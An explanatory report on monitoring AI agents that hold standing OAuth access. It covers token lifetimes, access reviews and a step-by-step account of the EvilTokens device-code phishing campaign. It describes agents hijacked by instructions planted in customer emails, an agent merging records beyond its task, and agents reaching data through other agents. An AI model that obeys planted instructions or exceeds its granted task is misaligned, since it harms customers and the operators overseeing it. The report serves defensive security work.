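# Security monitoring of always-on AI agents and of human user sessions

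## How people and AI agents get access to systems

Security monitoring means recording what happens on an organisation's computer systems and checking those records for signs of misuse. A company might log each sign-in to its mail, each file an account opens and each change to a customer's details, and alert its security staff when something looks wrong. To be useful, a log entry has to include an identity, the record a system uses to recognise a person or program and decide what it may do. Organisations built most of their monitoring around people, who log in, work for some hours and log out. They now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. An agent can work continuously for months on permission that a person gave it once.

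### How a person gets in

A person logging in to a company's mail system usually types a username and password. Many systems also require a second factor, which is separate evidence of identity such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts logins into levels of assurance and requires two distinct factors at the middle level.

Users would otherwise have to log in again for every click, so the system starts a session, which lasts from a user's login until the system ends or rechecks that login. NIST's *Session Management* describes the mechanism. At login, the service generates a random secret at least 64 bits long and shares it with the user's software. A browser typically keeps the secret in a cookie and sends it back with each request. As long as the browser can provide the secret, the service accepts that the requests come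 from the person who logged in. Logging out erases the secret.

People forget to log out, so services also run two timers. An inactivity timeout ends the session after the user has done nothing for a set period. An overall timeout ends it regardless of activity, and NIST advises setting this to 30 days or less at the lowest assurance level. Any activity restarts the inactivity timer, but only successful reauthentication restarts both. Reauthentication is meant to confirm that the user is still present.

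### How a program gets in

A program cannot prove its identity with a phone or fingerprint, so it uses a stored credential. Security staff use the term non-human identity for any identity that software uses, whether the software is a backup script or an AI agent.

The crudest way to give a program access is an API key, a long fixed string that a service gives to a developer (an API is an interface that lets one program call another). The program sends the key with each request, and the key works for anyone who has it until somebody changes it. Several programs often share one key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

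Google defines a service account as an account that belongs to an application instead of to an individual user. The application signs a request with its private cryptographic key and receives an access token, a short-lived credential that it presents with each request to a service. When the token expires, the application signs another request. No user has to consent, because the application is acting for itself.

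Neither arrangement suits a program that needs to work on a particular person's mail or files. For a long time, people usually gave such programs their passwords. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists several problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach far more than it needed. The person could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other program that used it. OAuth replaces the shared password with an OAuth grant, which is a user's or administrator's recorded permission for an application to reach an account. The grant lasts until it expires or someone revokes it.

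AI agents fit into this scheme fairly easily. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, treats an agent that calls outside services as one more client application. Whether agents also need their own category of identity is still an open question.

### One grant, from the click to the hourly renewal

A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-support agent day and night. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up the sender in a customer database, fetches receipts and manuals from a file store, and writes replies. It makes 120 calls an hour to the mail service, database and file store, or 2,880 a day.

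*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model connected to a memory and a set of tools, some of which retrieve information while others change things. The support agent has both kinds of tool, since it can look up information in a database and send replies. The model chooses the steps for each customer, whereas an ordinary script follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand.

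Its access to the mail system began when the manager of the support team connected the team's mailbox. OAuth has a name for each party. The manager is the resource owner, the agent is the client, the mail system is the resource server, and an authorization server, which the mail provider may run itself, issues the tokens. The grant came about like this:

1. The retailer's developer registers the agent with the authorization server, which issues a client identifier and a client secret. The identifier is public. The agent has to keep the secret to itself.
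2. The manager clicks "Connect mailbox" on the agent's settings page. Her browser goes to the authorization server, carrying the agent's identifier, an address to return to, and a list of scopes, meaning the particular permissions that the agent wants (here, to read and send mail).
3. The authorization server checks who she is. If she has no session there, she logs in, with her second factor if the server requires one. The server then displays the scopes and asks whether she agrees.
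4. She clicks "allow". The server sends her browser back to the agent's address with an authorization code. The code works once and expires quickly; Hardt recommends a maximum of ten minutes.
5. The agent's own server sends the code directly to the authorization server, together with the client secret. The tokens therefore never pass through the manager's browser, and the agent never handles her password.
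6. The authorization server replies with an access token, its lifetime in seconds, and a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent can use to obtain new access tokens without a new login. The lifetime in Hardt's sample reply is 3,600 seconds, or one hour.
7. The agent sends the access token with each request to the mail system, which checks the token and responds.

The manager is not involved after step 4. When the access token expires after an hour, the mail system rejects it, and the agent sends its refresh token and client secret to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. An agent that keeps track of the time can renew the token before it is rejected. The agent never sends the refresh token to the mail system. The support agent repeats this every hour for each of its three services, so it renews access tokens 72 times a day without logging in.

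Under its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice issues tokens that expire after one hour by default, and it refuses requests to extend them. If a thief got hold of a token that lasted eight hours, the ministry could not cut off access until the eight hours had passed. It tells its application teams to use refresh tokens instead, which renew access automatically so that users don't have to log in repeatedly.

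*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, distinguishes a refresh token from the user's grant of permission. The token neither creates nor extends the grant, and can only be used to get new access tokens while the grant lasts. In Watson's example, a server requires applications to exchange their refresh tokens at least every 7 days, and a user has granted access for 10 days. An application that first returns on day 8 can no longer use its refresh token, although the grant has two days left. Under the same rules, the support agent would never reach the 7-day limit because it renews hourly, but the manager would have to approve it again after 10 days.

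OAuth 2.0 itself requires neither limit. Watson notes that the standard sets no binding rule for when refresh tokens expire, though many providers have since added their own. Microsoft's refresh tokens expire by default after 90 days without use. Microsoft also issues a new refresh token at every renewal, so an agent that renews hourly restarts the 90-day count every hour. Google allows each user account 100 refresh tokens per application and cancels the oldest without notice when the application obtains another.

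None of this depends on the manager's session. NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, since access and refresh tokens can stay valid long after she has left. Microsoft documents what happens to the refresh token of an application that runs on a server and keeps a client secret, as the support agent does. The token still works after the user changes her password or uses single sign-out, which logs her out of all her applications together. It stops working if she or an administrator revokes her refresh tokens. It also stops working if an administrator resets her password through the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre, but not if the reset is done through the Azure portal.

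Some providers offer a way to tie the two together. Administrators of Google's cloud service can require users to log in again after a set period of 1 to 24 hours. When that period ends, an application using the user's cloud permissions starts to get errors. Google therefore tells developers not to use a user's credentials for long jobs on a server.

Where no such rule applies, the support agent has standing access, meaning permission that stays in force even when no one is using it.

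### Running all the time and holding access all the time

People use "always-on" for agents that differ a good deal in how they run, and the differences matter for what there is to monitor.

The support agent runs continuously. At any hour its program is running, its tokens are valid and its calls are arriving.

Suppose the same retailer has an invoice agent that starts when a supplier's invoice arrives, takes 40 seconds to file it, and stops. With 20 invoices a day, the agent runs for about 13 minutes in total, but its refresh token stays in storage all day and would work at any hour. Plenty of ordinary software already behaves this way. Watson mentions travel and task-management applications that work in the background on a user's calendar or inbox.

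An organisation can also create an agent for a single task, give it credentials for that task, and remove both at the end. The task may take days or weeks, as with an agent South describes that sets up a new employee by arranging equipment with the IT department, an entry in the HR system and enrolment in benefits. Such an agent runs for longer than any single access token lasts, so it needs a way to authenticate for the whole period. If nobody withdraws its credentials when the employee is settled in, the access remains after the agent is gone.

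These cases differ because a program and its permission have different lifetimes. Otsuka and colleagues similarly sort non-human identities by how long they last: a running process is short-lived, a configured agent lasts for a session or a task, and authority that a person has delegated lasts as long as the grant. When operators restart the support agent to install an update, the old process ends and the new one uses the same three refresh tokens.

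### How such an identity goes wrong

An identity like the support agent's can go wrong in three ways. A monitoring method that catches one may miss another, so it helps to know which ones each method can detect.

In a stolen-credential failure, an outsider uses the agent's token. For example, an attacker might find the agent's access token for the customer database in a carelessly stored log file and use it to copy records from another computer. The agent itself does nothing unusual and may keep answering customers throughout. Ordinary software has the same problem, and NIST lists weaknesses in authentication among the risks that agents share with other programs.

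A misdirected agent is the real agent following instructions that an outsider has planted. For example, a customer's email might tell the agent to look up other customers' addresses and include them in its reply. If the model takes this for a legitimate instruction, the agent carries it out with its own valid tokens. NIST calls this agent hijacking and defines it as an attack that places malicious instructions in data that an agent may take in. The attacker needs no account or password. According to Kim and colleagues, the attacker only needs to control something the agent will retrieve, such as a public web page or a document.

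An overreaching agent exceeds its task without an outsider's involvement. For example, a customer complains of receiving every message twice, so the support agent merges two similar records it finds in the database. The records belong to a father and son with the same name. The agent had permission to edit records, but nobody had told it to merge accounts.

US officials drew much the same distinction in a request for information in the Federal Register (2026). The request separates attacks that reach a model through hostile data from harm done by an uncompromised model, for instance one that meets the literal terms of its goal in a way nobody intended. It also lists models with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If an outsider planted the backdoor, the model belongs with the misdirected agent, since it is also following an outsider's instruction,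 though one that arrived earlier and by another route.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises a different grouping by OWASP, a non-profit project on software security. The "agent goal hijack" category closely matches the misdirected agent. "Tool misuse" includes both misdirection and overreach, because it covers agents that misuse legitimate tools as a result of ambiguous prompts, excessive permissions or poisoned inputs. That grouping suits a developer who is deciding how to restrict a tool, but the cause matters more to an investigator, who has to work out whether to look for an intruder, a planted message or a fault in the agent's own judgement.

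One incident can also lead to another. For example, a planted instruction might cause the support agent to send its access token to an outside address. Once the outsider uses that token, the retailer has a stolen credential as well as a misdirected agent.

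## Why monitoring built around login sessions misses agents

Security teams monitor people with a few standard controls, most of which start from a login and are designed for a user with a body, who sleeps, goes home and can only be in one place. The retailer's support agent has three refresh tokens and never logs in. Nearly every control goes wrong when applied to the agent, though device checks carry over better than the rest.

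### Timers and second factors

Idle timeouts are based on the assumption that an inactive user has left the desk. NIST's current timeout limits are in *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of revision 4 of its authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B.

| Assurance level | Overall timeout | Inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days (recommended) | optional |
| 2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
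| 3 | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A service must set a definite overall time limit at every level, but the only figure NIST makes compulsory is the 12 hours at level 3. After an idle timeout at level 2, the user can continue with just a password or fingerprint if the browser still has the session secret. At level 3, the user has to repeat the whole login.

The support agent makes a call every 30 seconds on average. If it spreads its calls evenly over its three services, each receives ten calls in any 15 minutes, so even the strictest idle timer would never run out. A thief's calls would reset the timer too. The invoice agent's twenty invoices, spread over 24 hours, arrive 72 minutes apart, so a one-hour timer would shut the agent out after almost every invoice, although nothing is wrong.

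Forced reauthentication requires someone to be there to log in again, and with the support agent nobody is. The agent's hourly renewal proves only that somebody still has the refresh token and the client secret. If the retailer applied the 24-hour limit anyway and the manager logged in at 9 a.m. on Friday, the agent would stop at 9 a.m. on Saturday and stay stopped until she returned on Monday. It would miss 5,760 calls in those 48 hours, and she would probably ask for an exemption on Monday morning.

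A second factor works because people usually keep their phones apart from their passwords, so a thief who guesses the password still lacks the phone. The manager supplied her second factor at most once, on the day she connected the mailbox. In the year since, the agent has renewed its tokens about 26,000 times without her supplying it again. The retailer could give the agent its own second factor, but if both secrets sit on the same server, whoever copies one can copy the other. Bound tokens, which work only for the holder of a particular key, protect better if the key cannot leave the hardware.

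NIST acknowledges that its guidelines use "person" for natural persons only and do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to APIs on someone's behalf. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the guidelines took their present title in the previous revision partly so that later revisions could cover machines. The fourth revision, published in July 2025, still leaves them out. An agent that runs for a year on one login therefore breaks none of the limits in the table, which were not written for agents.

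### Place, hours and device

Services can also monitor activity during a session. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) makes this optional and lists the signals a service may use: usage patterns and timing, typing rhythm, device and browser, location, and characteristics of the network address. Several familiar alerts use one or two of these signals.

An "impossible travel" alert calculates how fast a user would have had to travel between two logins. If someone logs in from London at 9:00 and from Sydney at 10:00, she would have had to cover about 17,000 kilometres in an hour, so one of the logins is probably not hers. The support agent has no logins to compare. Engineers could run the same rule on its API calls, but the result would depend on how the retailer hosts the agent. Copies in data centres in Ireland and Singapore would set off the alert all day, while a thief using a server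 in the same data centre as the agent would never set it off.

The usual idea of a suspicious address is also reversed for agents. NIST gives a cloud service as an example of an unexpected origin that might prompt extra checks on a login. The support agent runs on a cloud service, so the retailer should worry about a call from a home broadband address instead.

Working-hours rules flag activity outside a person's normal day. The retailer bought the agent partly to answer customers at 3 a.m., so its staff have to switch the rule off for that identity. A thief using the agent's credentials could then make calls at 3 a.m. without triggering the rule, and those calls would be mixed in with 120 legitimate ones an hour.

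A device check tests whether a login comes from a computer that the organisation manages. For an employee, this is usually a laptop with the company's management software on it. NIST also counts virtual machines and other infrastructure as managed devices if they run such software, so the retailer can enrol the server that hosts the agent. If the service supports it, the retailer can then refuse calls from anywhere else. This is harder if an outside vendor hosts the agent. The check also doesn't stop an agent misdirected by a planted instruction, because the agent's calls still come from the enrolled server.

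### Scoring a session

User behaviour analytics software combines many signals to compare each session with what that person normally does, then gives the session a risk score. If an accountant who usually opens 30 files a day opens 4,000 at midnight from a new laptop, the session gets a high score. When a service suspects fraud, NIST recommends that it reauthenticate the user, end the session or notify support staff.

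The support agent doesn't have sessions to score. In a sense its one session began when the manager clicked "allow", but a total over 14 months is little help in judging this morning's activity. Engineers can divide the activity into periods, such as an hour each, and compare each period with a baseline, a model of the identity's normal activity. How well that works depends on the statistics and has little to do with logins. Signals such as typing rhythm are not available at all.

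If the score does come out high, asking the agent for a password is pointless, so the retailer has to either cut off the agent, which also stops the customer service, or find a person to investigate. With a human account, the company can ask the employee to confirm her identity on her phone. A false alarm takes her only a few seconds, so companies can set the threshold fairly low.

A misdirected agent may not get a high anomaly score. If a customer's email tricks an AI support agent into sending out other customers' addresses, the log shows a few database lookups and a reply, as it does for any other email.

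### EvilTokens, and what happens after a login

Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* describes the policies in Conditional Access, Microsoft's system for setting conditions on access, as evaluating each sign-in attempt. Renewals can also be checked. When Microsoft lengthened the life of its refresh tokens, it explained that its servers still apply access policies and risk checks to the user and the device before issuing each new access token. But these checks depend on the policies an administrator has written, and if none of them blocks the address or the device, the holder of a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens.

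A criminal service called EvilTokens exploited this on a large scale in 2026. It used an OAuth procedure designed for televisions and printers, which have no convenient keyboard. The television displays a short code, its owner types the code into a web page on her phone and logs in there, and the television receives the tokens. As Microsoft explains, the person authenticates on a different device from the one that asked for access, so nothing ties the two together firmly. The attack went roughly like this:

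1. The victim receives an email about a shared document, such as a construction bid. Its links run through respectable websites, which helps it past mail filters.
2. When the victim reaches the last page, a script asks Microsoft for a device code. The code is valid for 15 minutes. Earlier attackers had put the code in the email itself, where it could expire before anyone read it.
3. The page displays the code, often copies it to the clipboard, and sends the victim to Microsoft's real login page.
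4. The victim pastes the code. Someone who is not logged in gives a password and completes the second factor. Someone who already has a session only has to confirm.
5. The attacker's server, which has been checking every three to five seconds, receives the tokens. The victim ends up on a harmless page such as DocuSign.

Every login control worked as designed, because the right person had logged in on the right website with the right phone. The attacker still obtained an access token and a refresh token valid for up to 90 days.

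An article in The Hacker News, contributed by a commercial partner, reported more than 340 affected organisations within five weeks. This matches first-hand research by Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Huntress counted 344 organisations in five countries between 2 and 19 March, after a few isolated cases in February. It could only count the cases it saw, and the real number turned out to be far higher. By the time Microsoft and its partners disrupted the EvilTokens phishing service in September, it had compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026).

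Huntress says without qualification that the tokens survived password resets, but Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit told Help Net Security that access could persist if nobody also revoked the sessions and tokens. Microsoft's documentation suggests that the outcome depends on who resets the password and how the user logged in. When a user changes her own password, Microsoft cancels refresh tokens from logins that used that password, but not from logins that used no password, such as a fingerprint login. An administrator's reset in the Entra admin centre cancels both. Microsoft also found that in some cases the attackers registered their own device within ten minutes, which gave them another long-lived token.

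The monitoring that was in place had few warning signs to detect. The attackers' servers ran on Railway, a legitimate hosting company for developers, and Huntress notes that Microsoft's risk scoring had no basis for rating its addresses as suspicious. The servers also imitated a plausible mix of current browsers. In a Microsoft podcast (2026), Jamie Levy of Huntress says the first alerts were the kind that don't immediately cause alarm. The campaign became obvious when the same few cloud addresses turned up at dozens of unrelated organisations in a week. A company looking only at its own logs would have missed that pattern.

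Huntress found many suspicious events in the sign-in records, so The Hacker News article goes too far when it claims that the attackers never produced a sign-in event that looked like an intrusion. On some accounts, renewals arrived twice a day, at 11 a.m. and 8 p.m., which pointed to a script rather than a person. This pattern stood out because the accounts belonged to people. The support agent is a script on a cloud server that already renews a person's permission 72 times a day, so two extra renewals would not stand out. A thief would need the agent's client secret as well as its refresh token, but a program that renews by itself has to keep both where it can read them.

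Stricter policies would have helped. Huntress recommends blocking the device-code procedure for everyone who doesn't need it. It also recommends requiring a managed device, which would have stopped the attacker's login. A later campaign gives some evidence that such policies work. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) reports that between July and September 2026 an attacker replayed stolen Microsoft 365 sessions and got into accounts at 79 organisations without facing the second factor. One of the attacker's addresses was also refused 1,052 times, all at four organisations whose Conditional Access policies blocked the sign-ins. Those policies checked the circumstances in which a token arrived, and a company can do the same for an agent.

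### Giving the agent a person's login

Some companies try to bring agents under the security controls designed for people by giving them human accounts. The retailer might create a user called "support-bot" with a password and a mailbox, and have the agent log in through the ordinary login page.

If the retailer enforces its usual rules on that account, the agent stops at the first request for a code from a phone and again whenever a session times out, and someone has to restart it. The obvious fixes are to exempt the account from the second factor, or to store the password and the secret that generates the codes in the agent's settings, where every developer on the team can read them. According to a commentary in SC Media, 29 million secrets turned up in public code on GitHub in 2025.

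Such exemptions are easy to get wrong. Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping* describes a campaign of 81 million login attempts that used an outdated OAuth procedure, in which a program hands a username and password straight to the authorization server. The attackers got into 78 accounts, 55 of which had active policies requiring a second factor. Some policies covered only certain applications or certain groups of users. One organisation's "Block Azure CLI" policy failed to block Azure CLI, the command-line tool that the attackers were imitating. Huntress does not describe any of these as agents' accounts, but an agent that logs in with only a username and password can do so only if the same gap is left open.

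Agents that go through human logins also make the records less reliable because, as the SC Media commentary argues, nobody can tell their events apart from a person's. The worst case is an agent that uses the manager's own account. If it changes a customer's details at 3 a.m., the log records the change under her name, even though she was asleep. After a month of such round-the-clock activity, the analytics software treats working at 3 a.m. and reading mail every few minutes as normal for her, so a real intruder in her account no longer looks unusual.

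### What is easier with an agent

Agents are in some ways much easier to monitor than people. An employee logs in from home, a hotel, a train and her phone. The support agent calls from one or two servers, so the retailer can use a network allowlist to accept only those addresses. Huntress did something close to the reverse during the EvilTokens campaign. After checking that none of its customers had received legitimate logins from Railway in the previous 14 days, it blocked Railway's addresses for all eligible customers. Some customers complained that they had received no warning. Restricting addresses is a much easier decision for a single agent with a known host, but an agent loses much of this advantage if it runs on employees' laptops or a vendor moves it between data centres.

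An agent also has a declared job. People who broke into human mailboxes in 2026 typically created inbox rules to hide messages from the owner. Employees create inbox rules for good reasons too, so a new rule is weak evidence of a break-in. The support agent reads mail, looks up customers and replies. It has no reason to create an inbox rule or register a new device, so the retailer could treat one such event as an emergency. This works only for actions clearly outside the job. It does not help with the two customers' records that the agent merged by mistake, since editing records is part of its work.

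The agent also has no personal privacy to protect. NIST warns that most of the characteristics a service can monitor in a session have privacy implications, and it requires a privacy risk assessment for collecting and storing them. An employer that records where its staff are and how they type is collecting personal information about them. The retailer can log the exact time of every call its agent makes and keep the logs indefinitely without harming anyone. Recording the content of those calls could harm customers, because it includes their names, addresses and complaints.

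### Old problems and new ones

Service accounts raised largely the same problems decades ago. Companies have long had backup scripts and payroll programs that run at night, hold permissions permanently and cannot answer a prompt on a phone. The idle timer, the second factor, the travel alert and the working-hours rule all fail for a backup script in the same way as for the support agent. A thief can steal the script's credential just as easily, and none of the accounts that EvilTokens broke into belonged to an AI agent.

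Many of the remedies have existed for years. The SC Media commentary notes that OAuth's procedure for programs acting on their own behalf has been in use for over a decade, and that narrow permissions and automatic key replacement are standard features. It argues that companies haven't configured them. Huntress found a similar gap in the protection of human logins. Of the more than 12,000 Microsoft customer environments it examined, 60% lacked more than half of the controls it recommends.

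Unlike earlier automated software, an AI agent chooses its own actions. A backup script makes only the calls its programmer wrote, so any other call almost certainly means an intruder, a fault or an unreported change. Attackers have tricked ordinary programs with hostile input for decades, but they generally needed a programming error, which a developer could find and fix. A customer support agent is supposed to read whatever customers write and decide what to do about it, so an attacker can plant an instruction in an ordinary message, and there is no faulty line of code to fix.

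The same freedom makes its unusual actions hard to interpret. Suppose the agent looks up a seven-year-old order that it has never accessed. A customer may have asked about an old receipt, or an attacker may have put instructions to look up the order in an email the agent read. The token, the server and the time of day would be the same in both cases.

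## Why periodic access reviews come too late

In an access review, a manager or owner periodically confirms or removes each identity's permissions. This common control doesn't depend on a login, and programs have permissions just as people do, so a company can review its agents with the procedure it already uses for staff. But reviews usually happen every three or six months, and an agent can do a lot in between.

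### One review, from export to evidence

Suppose the retailer reviews access to its customer database every 90 days:

1. An administrator exports a list of every account in the database with its permissions. One row might show that a refunds clerk can read and edit customer records, and another that the support agent can do the same.
2. Security staff send each row to someone who can judge it. The manager of the support team gets the rows for her own staff, and the engineer who runs the nightly backup gets the row for the backup script.
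3. The reviewers compare each row with the job and mark it "confirm" or "revoke". If the refunds clerk moved to purchasing in May, she no longer needs to edit customer records.
4. Administrators remove whatever the reviewers revoked.
5. Security staff file the export, the decisions and the managers' sign-off as evidence for auditors.

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Maintaining User Accounts* tells state agencies to review each user's level of access, look for idle or orphaned accounts, and check whether users have completed any required training. An agency can review one application at a time or a whole system, and its own systems staff can do the work.

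### What the rules require

The retailer takes card payments, so it has to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). Requirement 7.2.4 covers user accounts, including those of outside vendors. At least once every six months, the retailer must check that each account's access still fits the person's job, and management must acknowledge that it does. The council suggests that direct managers review their teams' access monthly and senior managers review their groups' access quarterly.

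Requirement 7.2.5.1 covers application and system accounts but sets no review interval. The company chooses the interval in its own risk analysis, then checks at that frequency that the access still suits the program's function. Assessors read the risk analysis, interview staff and examine the results of past reviews. A retailer could therefore comply by reviewing its agents once a year, if its analysis supported that interval. Both requirements have been compulsory since 31 March 2025. If the customer database is separate from the systems that handle card data, the requirements may not apply to the support agent.

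US federal agencies follow a broader catalogue of controls, NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020), which other organisations can use voluntarily. Its control AC-2 requires an organisation to assign account managers, specify the privileges of each account, require approval for new accounts and review existing ones. Each organisation decides how often to carry out these reviews. Neither text fixes how often anyone must review a program's access.

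An agent's access may also be missing from the export. The support agent reads the team's mailbox through an OAuth grant that the manager approved, so a list of mail accounts shows the mailbox but not necessarily the agent. Someone has to export the grants separately. Material Security, which sells software for monitoring such grants, reported in The Hacker News that 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor them at scale and another 33% rely on manual work such as spreadsheets and occasional checks.

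### The arithmetic of a 90-day interval

If reviews happen every 90 days and a permission is equally likely to become wrong at any moment between them, it stays wrong for 45 days on average and 90 days at worst. If the retailer takes two weeks after the export to remove the permission, these figures rise to 59 and 104 days.

The same delay matters more for an agent than for a person. An employee who looks up 50 customers each working day makes about 1,600 lookups in 45 days, while the support agent makes 129,600 calls in the same period.

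Intrusions are often much shorter than the 90 days between reviews. In 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI sales chat agent, in an intrusion that lasted 4.5 days. If such an intrusion starts at a random time, the chance that a review falls within it is 4.5 divided by 90, or 5%. More frequent reviews would raise that chance, but the retailer would need a review every 4.5 days to be sure of holding one during the intrusion.

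| Interval between reviews | Average time a permission stays wrong | Longest time | Chance that a review falls within a 4.5-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 91 days | 182 days | 2.5% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 5% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 15% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 64% |

Even a review during the intrusion would probably miss it, because the reviewer sees what an identity may do, and theft doesn't change that. The support agent's row shows the same right to read and edit customer records before, during and after the theft. The row also looks the same if a customer's email misdirects the agent, or if the agent mistakenly merges the records of a father and son.

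A review can occasionally find something an intruder left behind. Some EvilTokens attackers registered their own devices on victims' accounts, and a reviewer with a list of devices might notice an extra one, but by then the attacker could have been reading the victim's mail for weeks.

Reviews are better at limiting damage in advance. If the manager had asked in March whether the support agent needed to edit customer records, she might have reduced its access to read-only. The agent then could not have merged the two customers' records, and a thief who took its database token in June could have copied records but not changed them.

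### What the reviewer doesn't know

Access reviews depend on a reviewer who can compare permissions with the job. A support manager knows roughly what each member of her team does, but she may have connected the agent's mailbox without knowing which database permissions the developer requested, and the developer may since have left. Tal Baron, chief executive of Arrakis Security, which sells security for AI agents, says that in most companies nobody owns an agent once people stop using it. Security staff then have to send the agent's entry to someone who can only guess which permissions it needs.

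Checking access properly also takes time. In a test described in *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023), people took an average of 14.47 minutes to look up what one user could do in 10 folders with Windows' own tool. At that rate, a manager with 25 staff would need about six hours to check 10 folders for each. The tool shows only one user at a time. An export is quicker to read, but it often lists group memberships without showing what each group can do.

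The incentives also favour approval. If the manager wrongly revokes one of the agent's permissions, customers stop getting answers that evening and she hears about it, whereas if she wrongly confirms one, probably nothing happens, at least for a while. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes how people who have to approve an agent's requests while it works start clicking "allow" without thinking after enough prompts, to keep the work moving. That warning isn't about access reviews, but a manager with 200 rows to confirm by Friday is in much the same position.

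Reviewers also judge permissions one at a time, although some are dangerous only in combination. The support agent can read mail from anyone, look up customers in the database, and send mail to any address. The mail administrator confirms the mail permissions and the database owner confirms the lookups, because a support agent needs both. Neither review shows that a stranger could email the agent and get it to send back customers' details.

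Security researchers call this combination of private data, outsiders' content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, nearly all of which met the conditions for a single hostile document to take them over. Companies already have rules against employees holding dangerous combinations of permissions, such as being able to both create a supplier and approve payments to it. They could write similar rules for agents, but the support agent needs all three abilities to do its job, so a reviewer who noticed the problem would still have to confirm its permissions.

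An agent may even reach data that its own permissions don't cover. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to a second agent with separate credentials. The first agent receives the results without holding the permission. If the support agent could ask the invoice agent for a supplier's bank details, that access wouldn't appear in an export of the support agent's permissions.

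### Agents that change between reviews

Employees' duties usually change a few times in a career, and their employer normally records the change, but developers can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon. In SC Media's *Who owns the agent?*, Vibhuti Sinha of Saviynt, which sells identity management software, says excessive access often starts when a developer gives an agent broad permissions so that it works during testing, and nobody remembers to narrow them afterwards.

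Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes "authority drift," in which an agent's access grows through steps that can each be reasonable. The agent takes on the access of a system it connects to, or a developer adds a tool to solve an immediate problem. No process evaluates the total, and after six months the agent may reach far more than anyone approved. Kovalsky works for Netskope, another security vendor, so he and Sinha both have products to sell that address the problem they describe.

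The model can change too, and an access review doesn't show this because an OAuth grant identifies the application but not the model it uses. Suppose the vendor of the support agent installs a new model three weeks after a review. The old model never used its permission to merge customer records, but the new one merges any two records that look alike. The permissions are the same, but the manager approved them based on her experience with the old model.

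### Dormant agents

In October 2026 Arrakis published figures on agents that had stopped running but still had access. It examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if a request reached their web address from outside the company, with no signature to prove who sent it. Anyone who knew the address could start some of these agents. Of all the agents examined, 19% had keys or tokens in their settings that never expired.

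Arrakis profits if companies worry about such agents, and its customers may not be typical. Help Net Security adds that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly, so a long gap doesn't always mean that anyone has forgotten them. A monthly agent never reaches 60 idle days unless it misses a run, but a quarterly agent is past 60 days about a third of the time, so it could add to the 76%. Schedules are less likely to explain the 44%, because only jobs that run about twice a year or less would reach 180 idle days without missing a run.

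A company with quarterly reviews would have held about two reviews in those 180 days. Either the companies in the sample didn't review these agents, or the reviewers approved their access anyway. The same could easily happen at the retailer. If it replaced the invoice agent with a newer product and nobody revoked the old agent's access, the old refresh token would remain in storage until it expired or somebody found it.

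### Reviewing when something changes

One alternative is to review an identity when something happens to it. AC-2 already includes a version of this. According to Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*, an organisation must notify account managers within a set time when it no longer needs an account, when a user leaves or transfers, and when a user's need for access changes.

For the support agent, the retailer could add a few more events: a new tool, a wider permission, a new model, or the departure of the manager who approved the grant. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). Kovalsky describes its core instruction as to list exactly what an agent can reach before granting access, and to revisit the list as its reach changes.

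If a developer adds a tool on Tuesday and the review takes place on Wednesday, a wrong permission lasts one day instead of 45. But a change prompts a review only if software records it as an event. If a colleague saves a spreadsheet of salaries in a folder that the support agent can read, the agent's permissions haven't changed, so nothing prompts a review. Too many events would also lead managers to approve by habit again. If the vendor updates the model every two weeks, the manager will soon confirm each update without reading about it, so the retailer might keep human review for new tools and wider permissions and run automatic tests when the model changes.

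### Letting unused permissions lapse

Access can also end because nobody uses it. The PCI Security Standards Council requires companies to remove or disable user accounts after 90 days of inactivity, but its rules for system accounts contain no equivalent. NIST's broader rule, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, requires an organisation to disable accounts that have expired, no longer have a user, break its policy or have been inactive for a period it chooses. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi chose 180 days and disables accounts within 24 hours of reaching that limit, according to its *AC-2(3) Account Management*. If Arrakis's customers applied the university's rule to their agents, they would switch off 44% of them.

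The result depends on what counts as use. The support agent renews its access tokens every hour, whether or not it has any work. If the retailer counts renewals, a forgotten agent will look active for as long as its program runs. The retailer needs to count the calls that read or change something instead. Even then, an outsider who started a dormant agent through an unprotected web address would make it look active again.

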